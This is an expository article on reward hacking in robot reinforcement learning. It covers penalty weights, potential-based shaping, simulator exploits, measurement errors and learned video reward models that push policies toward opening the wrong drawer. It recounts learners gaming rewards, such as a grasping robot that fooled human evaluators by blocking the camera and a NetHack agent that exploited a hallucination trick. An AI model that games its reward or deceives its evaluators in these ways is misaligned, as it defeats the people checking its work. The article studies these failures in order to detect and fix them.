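$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c - v \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the commanded velocity, $v$ is the actual velocity, and $\sigma$ sets how slowly the reward falls as the difference between them grows. The reward is 1 when they match exactly. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot that should be standing still but drifts at 0.2 m/s gets 0.85.

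The trouble is that the curve is flat at its peak. Let $g(v)$ be the effect of drifting at speed $v$ on everything else in the return. Stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still, for instance, in which case $g$ rises as $v$ moves away from 0. The total for a robot commanded to stand still, and its slope, are

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v), \qquad f'(v) = -\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g'(v).$$

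At $v = 0$ the first part of the slope is zero, so $f'(0) = g'(0)$. If $g'(0)$ is positive, however small, some forward drift scores better than none.

The drift this argument predicts may be small. By our own arithmetic, if $g$ rises by 0.1 points for each metre per second, the drift that maximizes reward is just over 1 cm/s, which hardly matters. If $g$ rises by 1 point, that drift is about 13 cm/s. Bora's robot did creep forward on every command to stand still. The remedy was an extra penalty of $\lambda |v|$, whose slope stays at $\lambda$ down to zero speed. Standing still is then at least a local optimum whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $g'(0)$. With a penalty weight of 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

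### Penalties that are too low or too high

Most robot rewards are weighted sums. A robot arm that has to press a button might earn points for pressing it and lose points for hitting the box around it, and the designer has to decide how many points to subtract for a collision.

Some invented numbers show how delicate this can be. Suppose pressing the button earns 10 points and standing still earns 0. A beginner presses the button on 10% of runs and collides on 80%. A rough but skilled policy presses it on 99% of runs and collides on 60%, while a careful one presses it on 95% and collides on 5%.

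| Collision penalty | Beginner | Rough policy | Careful policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 9.48 | The rough policy scores best |
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 9.45 | The careful policy scores best, and a beginner gains by trying |
| 5 | −3 | 6.9 | 9.25 | The careful policy scores best, but a beginner does better by standing still |
| 200 | −159 | −110.1 | −0.5 | Standing still scores best |

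Only penalties between about 0.73 and 1.25 both favour the careful policy and give an unskilled robot more reward for trying than for not trying. A penalty of 5 ranks the policies correctly, but a robot that learns by small improvements may stop trying to press the button long before it becomes careful.

Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, produced this failure in simulation by sharply raising the collision penalties in a button-pressing task. They used Domino, an existing method that trains a set of policies to perform well and differ from one another. Its policies stopped touching the button altogether, and their returns were near zero. The paper's own method first searches over whole arm movements and then trains policies starting from the best ones. Under the same penalties, all of its policies pressed the button and had much higher returns.

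So even with the high penalty, a better policy than inaction existed, and Domino's search failed to find it. An engineer who saw only the motionless arm could not have known whether to lower the penalty or improve the exploration.

Each further requirement adds another weight to guess. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated navigation task with several such penalties, including one for entering lava. The lava often blocked the way to the goal, and most choices of weights led to a policy that either broke the rule or navigated badly. The paper proposes that the designer set a limit on each unwanted behaviour and the algorithm find the weights. Limits are easier to specify than weights, but the designer still has to think of every behaviour that needs one.

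### The joint that nobody mentioned

Bora's humanoid was penalized for twisting its waist until training moved to rough terrain. Bora then removed the penalty because the settings came from a different robot, which turns using its hips. Under the new policy, the humanoid walked with its waist twisted to the 45° limit on every step.

The logs did not show this, and anyone using them to choose between the two policies would have chosen the twisted one. It had a higher mean reward than the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fell on fewer runs (2.8% against 5.3%). The rewards may not be strictly comparable, since the correction changed the reward function, but the fall rates are.

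The cause is similar to that of the drift. If the reward has no term for a joint's angle $q$, the angle still has a slight effect $g(q)$ on the rest of the return, for example by improving balance a little. If $g$ keeps rising as the joint turns one way, the best angle is at the joint's limit $q_{\max}$. A penalty $\mu (q - q_0)^2$ for straying from a normal angle $q_0$ moves the best angle away from the limit as long as the slope of $g$ stays below $2\mu(q_{\max} - q_0)$.

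A variable left out of the reward therefore doesn't stay at a sensible default. Here the reward left out the robot's waist joint, and the omission affected every step. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and is rewarded for reaching it.

The twisted policy fell less often, so it may well have been better if the only aim were to stay upright. The waist matters because people also want a humanoid to face where it is going and to turn its upper body on request. Bora had assumed this without writing it down.

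### Bonuses for progress

An all-or-nothing reward is hard to learn from, so designers often add *shaping rewards* for progress along the way. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that they can greatly speed up learning, but that careless ones can teach the robot to run in circles to collect the progress bonus repeatedly.

Suppose a delivery robot starts 5 m from its destination, moves 1 m per step, and earns 10 points for delivering its parcel. The discount factor is 0.99. The designer adds 1 point for every metre of progress, with no penalty for moving away. After discounting, a robot that drives straight there earns 4.90 points in bonuses and 9.61 for the delivery, for a total of 14.51. A robot that moves one metre forward and one metre back forever never delivers the parcel, but it earns a bonus on every second step, for a discounted total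 of 50.25.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a learner earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles.

Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, includes the right charge for moving back. Over a run of $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

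$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Writing out the first few terms shows why. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. Every later state cancels in the same way except the last. Over an endless run $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, provided that $\Phi$ is bounded, and this leaves

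$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The policy doesn't affect where the run starts, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If a run can end, $\Phi$ should be zero at the final state, or the leftover term could favour some ways of ending over others.

For the delivery robot, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the destination in metres. The shaping rewards then total exactly 5 points both for driving straight there and for going back and forth. With the delivery included, the robot that drives straight there gets 14.61 points and the one that goes back and forth gets 5. If the designer instead subtracted 1 point per metre of retreat, discounting would leave the back-and-forth robot with a net gain of about 0.5 points. That gain is harmless here, but it shows why the formula contains $\gamma$.

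Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves the best policies and that no other form is safe in general, because any other shaping reward changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use another form safely. For example, a bonus for passing a checkpoint is harmless if the robot can earn it only once. But in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the targets reappeared after the boat hit them, and the learner circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race.

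Potential shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of behaviours, so it can't repair a bad reward. A shaped version of the Lego reward would still favour flipping the block. Shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning, since Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that the benefit depends on the learner's initial estimates of future reward and on the rewards the task already provides.

### Flaws in the simulator

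A reward can be adequate in the real world and fail in a simulator because the simulator allows something that reality doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 such stories from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the researchers involved. In one, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At first the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area. The hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, and the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' fort. Surfing worked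 because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

The usual reward for moving forward fast relies on a termination rule to require anything like walking, though engineers seldom think of that rule as part of the reward. Simulated humanoids usually train with a termination height, which ends a run if the torso drops too low. Its main purpose is to save computing time and to stop thrashing on the floor from obscuring what the robot did well before it fell. Batra and colleagues removed the rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with each foot almost never touching the ground. They were looking for variety, so this was a pleasant surprise.

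A policy that slides on its hooked legs would probably fail on a real robot, because a real floor has no software bugs. But hardware also has properties that its designers forget. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz. The best-scoring circuit was a radio receiver that used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The scoring function sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which the signal looked stable. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers, but no test in that laboratory would have revealed this.

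### Errors outside the reward

Bora argues that engineers focus too much on the reward function. Other quantities in a training pipeline also stand in for something physical, and they can indicate success when there is none. These errors fall outside Skalse's definition of reward hacking, which covers only reward functions, but they matter here because engineers use the same quantities to detect reward hacking.

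The first of these quantities controls the curriculum, which makes the task harder as the robot improves. Bora's humanoid was learning to lift one leg by following a reference motion. The curriculum increased the size of the lift whenever the tracking error, averaged over all the joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The error passed this check every time, so the lift increased seven times, as fast as the settings allowed, even though the robot was keeping both feet on the ground. The lifting hip missed its target by 59°, or about 1.03 radians.

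The check missed the hip's error because it averaged the error over all joints and the whole movement. If one joint out of $n$ is wrong by $e$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the movement, it adds only $\rho e / n$ to the average. With ten joints and $\rho = 0.3$, the hip's error added about 0.03 radians, and the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07. The hip would have had to be off by more than a full turn to fail the check on its own. A rule against falling also didn't help, because the robot kept both feet on the ground and didn't fall. Bora recommends checking the largest error instead of the average, confirming that the lifted foot carries no weight, and counting how often the check refuses, since a check that always passes provides no information.

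A check can also be impossible to pass. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, at a stage when even the reference motion achieved only about 30%. When Bora started a new training stage from a saved policy, the curriculum reset without warning. The top commanded speed fell from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s and didn't rise again for 2,000 training iterations.

Automating the curriculum adds another reward that can be badly designed. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to vary the resistance of a simulated robot's joints. They rewarded it for the difference between two learners' scores, which was meant to produce tasks that were hard but possible. The adversary seemed to detect which learner it was facing, then made the task easy for one and very hard for the other. Dennis and colleagues never fully established how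 it distinguished them.

Tests can also mislead. Bora tested balance by starting many simulated robots together, waiting a fixed time, and pushing them all at once. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. Bora found that all the robots were at the same point in their stride when they were pushed, and that point happened to be a bad one. Testing more robots would have made the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. When each robot was instead pushed at a random moment within a one-second window, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 27%, 35% and 47% at 2.0 m/s.

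Two other measurement errors made policies look better than they were. One policy never lifted the robot's foot, but the foot appeared to reach 61–69% of its target height during training because the random noise added to the robot's actions, which makes it try new things, was tipping the foot onto its toe. Bora's test program also reported the strongest push that caused no falls in *any one* direction, although it was supposed to support a claim about *every* direction. In one of the other directions, 38% of the robots fell.

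The last error was in the reference motion. The leg-lift pose was within every joint limit, but it put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the foot it was standing on, so any robot that held the pose would topple. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each one improved the quantity it was meant to improve, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. The reward penalised falling heavily, so the best available policy was to stay close to the reference pose while keeping both feet down.

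No reward could have solved the original problem, because the reference motion was physically impossible. Tilting the supporting leg by 20° in the reference fixed this by moving the centre of mass almost over the foot. Bora then sent the corrected motion directly to the joints and left the policy to make adjustments. Even without adjustments, the raised foot stayed off the ground throughout. When the policy had to discover the tilt through reward alone, it tilted the leg by only 1–3°.

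### More capable learners

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how reward errors interact with the learner's ability. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, rather than for robots. The rewards were of three types. Some gave the wrong weights to the right concerns. Others used a different quantity for the same idea, such as average traffic speed instead of commuting time. The rest measured the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period. The collision penalties are an example of the first type, and the Lego reward of the second.

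The proxies led to hacking in five of the nine cases. More capable learners, such as those with larger networks or longer training, often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly. In one traffic task, smaller networks let cars merge from a slip road, but larger ones learned to block it. This kept the average speed high because the main road moved fast while the cars on the slip road waited. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

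Newer work suggests that this problem has not gone away. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Klissarov and colleagues (2024) in the dungeon game NetHack, where the task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The learner received extra reward for events that a language model rated as progress, and it reached an unprecedented success rate of 40%. It did this by eating a monster on the first level that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes other monsters change their appearance at random, and the task counted as complete once one of them looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had been tested with the same success check but had not discovered this trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the language model's guidance had made the learner better at exploring. If so, a better source of reward exposed an error in a hand-written check that had seemed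 sound.

In robotics, language models now also write reward functions. In the best-known system, Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes the reward as program code, a simulator trains policies on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Eureka can try many more combinations of terms and weights than a person would, so it should help particularly with badly chosen weights. But a person still writes the task score that Eureka uses to decide which reward worked best. If that score were the height of a Lego block's bottom face, Eureka would select rewards that teach robots to flip blocks. Neither Bora nor Dharna and colleagues compare language-model rewards with hand-written ones on a robot, so their work doesn't show which are easier to hack.

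### Can engineers fix this by iteration?

Hand-written rewards usually need revision, so engineers train the robot, watch it, fix what looks wrong and train it again. This makes the errors less alarming. Bora found and corrected every error described above, and the hide-and-seek researchers added a few walls to stop the hiders from running away. But *AI Finds A Way* includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many go unnoticed or how often rewards work as intended.

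Iterating on a reward is also getting faster and less compute-intensive, at least in simulation. Roy described it in 2024 as slow and costly, because every change to the reward requires training a policy to completion again. Bora's four stages of training took about 14 hours on a laptop. On a physical robot, each round still wears the hardware, requires supervision and may break objects.

Iteration works well when the bad behaviour is frequent and obvious on video. An engineer will notice a flipped block or a bicycle going in circles the first time they watch. Iteration works much less well when the engineer relies on logged numbers, as people must when thousands of simulated robots train at once. An engineer who kept every change that raised the reward and reduced falls would have kept the twisted waist. Choosing between versions by their scores is also optimisation, so it can exploit errors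 in those scores just as training does.

It can also lead the engineer to look for the fault in the wrong place. The seven attempts to fix the leg lift were reasonable, but they couldn't succeed because the fault was in the reference motion. A quick calculation of the robot's centre of mass would have shown this before any training.

A more serious limitation is that a fix is known to work only for the learner and conditions that the engineer tested. A reward that worked through ten rounds with a small network may fail with a larger one, as in Pan's traffic task, and those ten rounds may give no warning. Dharna and colleagues conclude that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". That seems right for a robot whose software will be retrained or whose surroundings will change. Thorough testing of a fixed policy that does one job in a closed cell can justify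 much more trust, because neither the policy nor its conditions will change afterwards.

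## What happens when a learned model scores the robot?

A designer who can't write a good reward can train a network to supply one. This network, called a *reward model*, takes a record of the robot's behaviour, often a video, and outputs a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to raise the score. The designer doesn't have to define a stacked block by the heights of its faces, but the score is still a proxy reward, and a policy can exploit its errors. For example, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that training against a reward model made a robot better at opening the drawer it was told to open, but also made it open the wrong drawer more often.

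### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't specify or demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. A person watches two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model assigns a reward to each observation and action, and these add up to a total $\hat R(\sigma)$ for a clip $\sigma$. The method assumes that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

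$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}.$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

The policy practises on the current reward model while people compare clips of its latest behaviour and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. With about an hour of human feedback, simulated agents learned new behaviours such as a backflip. Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This is probably because the people comparing clips soon see any trick the policy finds.

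### The hand in front of the camera

Human feedback doesn't prevent reward hacking if the trick also fools the evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same case and report that the evaluator mistook the simulated hand's hovering for a grasp.

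The reward model may have learned the evaluator's judgements accurately, but those judgements were wrong because a single camera image gives little information about depth. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have reinforced the mistake, while a side view would have exposed it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish this problem from a reward model that generalises poorly from correct judgements, which further feedback can fix.

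### Scoring any task from video

Collecting comparisons for every new task takes time, so newer reward models are designed to score any task from a video and a written instruction. They usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to rate a robot's attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so the team created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns only partial credit if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

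*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The model estimates how far the task has progressed, whether it has succeeded, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. In a successful demonstration, the target for progress is the fraction of the video that has passed. Failed attempts have no such natural label, so the model learns from them by comparing them with successes. It also trains on videos played backwards, in which progress should fall, and on videos paired with the instruction for another task, which should score zero.

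Both teams then used their models to train real robots:

| Task | Before training | Reward model used | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | RoboReward-8B | 50% |
| | | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% |
| | | None (a person gave the rewards) | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | RoboReward-8B | 80% |
| | | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% |
| | | None (a person gave the rewards) | 90% |
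| Single-stage task in the Robometer experiments | 20% | Robometer | 85% |
| | | RoboReward-4B | 55% |

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the larger gains are too big to be due to chance. The comparison with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robot tasks, dates from January 2026.

Liang and colleagues say the result with RoboReward-4B was weaker because the model often gave top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object. These scores ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They report that the policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object.

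In separate simulations, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that a reward model's accuracy on stored videos is a useful guide to how well it will work in training. But success rates don't show what a policy does when it fails.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues measured the failures separately. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded on 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures on 14.1%.

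The team then trained this policy by reinforcement learning, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. As a control, they repeated the training using the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They tested all the policies on the same 512 seeds, each of which fixes the random details of one attempt. They determined the outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers.

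| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise in the control is well within the margin of error. Both outcomes rose in all five training runs with Robometer and in three more on a second machine. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

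Liang and colleagues recommend a slightly different reward, which penalizes each step, adds credit for progress, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This reward raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures had passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes.

The effect carried over to a real Franka arm, which ran the policies without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy had wrong-object failures 8.3% of the time. That rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The trials are too few to show that Robometer improved success. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is clearer,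 at 14.2 points with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25.

These results also contain a hackable pair in Skalse's sense, even if only success matters. Across eight simulated training runs per reward, policies trained with Robometer had an average Robometer score 0.056 higher than those trained on the completion signal, but their success rate was 4.5 points lower. An engineer who trained only with Robometer would not see this shortfall, because success went up.

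### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers usually check whether a reward model separates successes from failures, and whether success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

AUROC, a common measure of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. When the only failures included were wrong-object failures, it fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing.

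The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little. The AUROC between successes and those other failures was 0.914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each type:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

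Even if Robometer had scored *every* wrong-object failure above *every* success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", almost all of Robometer's scores fell to about 0.01, so it detected that opening a drawer was the wrong kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", it scored attempts that had opened the middle drawer higher (0.75 on average) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same error by a smaller margin. Both models had been trained on mismatched instructions, but evidently not on enough examples of the robot performing the right action on the wrong object.

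### Which behaviours become more common

The rise in both outcomes follows from a standard result about reinforcement learning that starts from a base policy $\pi_0$ and penalises moving away from it. Let $y$ be a whole attempt, $r(y)$ its score, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ produces it. Suppose that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

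The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over attempts by the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and so allows stronger optimisation.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

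$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is best when $\pi = \pi^*$, where $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each attempt under $\pi_0$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot succeeds on 20% of attempts, which score 0.8, and acts on the wrong object on 15%, which score 0.7. The other 65% fail in other ways and score 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, $e^{1.4} = 4.06$ and $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. Multiplying the shares gives 0.99, 0.61 and 0.79, which rescale to about 41%, 25% and 33%. Wrong-object failures rise from 15% to about 25% of attempts, even though the reward model correctly scores them below successes.

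The table also shows stronger optimisation, and what happens if the reward model scores wrong-object failures at 0.9, above successes.

| Score for wrong object | $\beta$ | Success | Wrong object | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 91% | 9% | under 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 15% | 85% | under 1% |

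When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If a type of outcome has share $p$ and average score $\bar r_c$, and the average over all attempts is $\bar r$, its new share is approximately

$$p\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right).$$

So an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the *overall* average, which is 0.33 in the invented case. On the real drawer task, the overall average was 0.32, while wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64. Training could therefore replace low-scoring failures with wrong-object failures as well as successes.

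Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring attempts matter most. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer the policy. In one training run on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The falling success rate would at least have alerted the engineer. Across all the restricted experiments, which included a third reward model, wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of 29 settings.

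The formula only approximates full training, because reweighting can't create behaviour that the starting policy never produced. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the reward gained in training, success rose by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across all eight training runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

### Predictions made before training

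Luo and colleagues applied the rule to a second simulated task before training, because predicting a new result is harder than explaining a known one. A robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a decoy cube, which was either blue or almost the same red.

Here the starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a decoy stack usually replaced a target stack. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for decoy and target stacks, not between decoy stacks and the average attempt. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one particular position. When the near-red decoy started in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the team predicted that training would increase decoy stacking. They predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places, or when the decoy kept that position but training mixed near-red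 decoys with blue ones, which Robometer scored much lower.

The rule correctly predicted the direction of change in all three arrangements, but made no prediction about its size. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the flagged arrangement and fell from 18% to 0% in the other two.

This gives engineers a check that needs fairly little data. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, score the attempts with the reward model, and compare the averages. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run used 5,040. The check was correct in all nine of their full-training experiments, and in seven of them it was done before training began.

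The check depends on choosing the right comparison. After the cubes swapped places, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. Under the rule from the drawer task, decoy stacks should have become more common, but they disappeared. An engineer has to understand which behaviours the policy is likely to exchange for one another, and has to suspect a particular kind of failure before labelling it.

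### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward. A wrong-object failure earns a high score because something in the scene moves in the right way. So after each attempt, they took the simulator's stored states, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the video again. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

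Training on this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the completion signal. On the Franka arm, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. Decoy stacks fell to zero in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

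A simpler fix failed. The team tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, but in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The re-rendering repair needs no labelled outcomes, but it needs a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene. A robot that trains in a real kitchen has no simulator state to restore. When there is a simulator, an engineer can often write a completion signal directly, as Luo and colleagues did for their controls. The repair is therefore most useful when the objects are easy to list but success is hard to define.

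It could also hide damage. If a robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer and the instruction doesn't mention the glass, the new frames show the glass standing upright. Luo and colleagues didn't test this kind of side effect. They tested two tasks in simulation, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task on a real robot.

They recommend training future reward models on more videos of the right action applied to the wrong object. That should help with drawers and cubes, but some failures don't show up on camera. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, so it may reward a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

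## How far can an imperfect reward be optimised before it does harm?

Training can often raise a proxy return a long way before the true return falls, but the proxy alone doesn't show when that will happen. Every method for limiting the damage needs some outside information, such as a base policy that behaves acceptably or an estimate of how closely the proxy follows the true reward. Skalse's definition doesn't help decide how far to optimise, because it classes almost every proxy as hackable, regardless of how much harm results.

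### Worse than what?

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan judge a proxy reward relative to a base policy $\pi_0$, such as an existing controller or an imitator. They argue that designers write a reward with some typical behaviour in mind, so a reasonable proxy should agree with the true reward on that behaviour. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy.

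Let $\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)F^\pi(s,a)$. These are the visit counts rescaled to add up to 1, so they give the share of (discounted) time that the policy spends on each action in each state. From here on, $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_P(\pi)$ are the average true reward $R$ and proxy reward $P$ under those shares. With $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_P$ as the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, $P$ is an *r-correlated proxy* if

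$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\left[\frac{P - J_P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P}\cdot\frac{R - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

Such a proxy is hackable if

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_0) \quad\text{for some } \pi \text{ that maximises } J_P.$$

Suppose a kitchen robot spends each minute waiting, wiping the counter, or sweeping crumbs under the fridge. The proxy reward comes from a camera and is highest for sweeping, because the floor immediately looks clean. The actual harm from sweeping depends on whether the house has mice.

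| | Wait | Wipe | Sweep under fridge | Average under base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy's share of time | 50% | 49% | 1% | |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.51 |
| True reward without mice | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| True reward with mice | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.48 |

The proxy correlates well with the true reward in both houses (0.96 without mice and 0.83 with them), and sweeping all day maximises the proxy return in both. On Skalse's definition, both pairs of rewards are hackable, since switching from wiping to sweeping raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. On the correlation definition, the proxy is hackable only in the house with mice. Without mice, sweeping all day gives a true return of 0.6, which is less than wiping could give but more than the base policy's 0.50.

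This seems closer to what engineers mean by harm, though whether optimisation counts as harmful then depends on the base policy. If the original controller was poor, the new policy can fall far short of what the robot could achieve and still not count as harmful.

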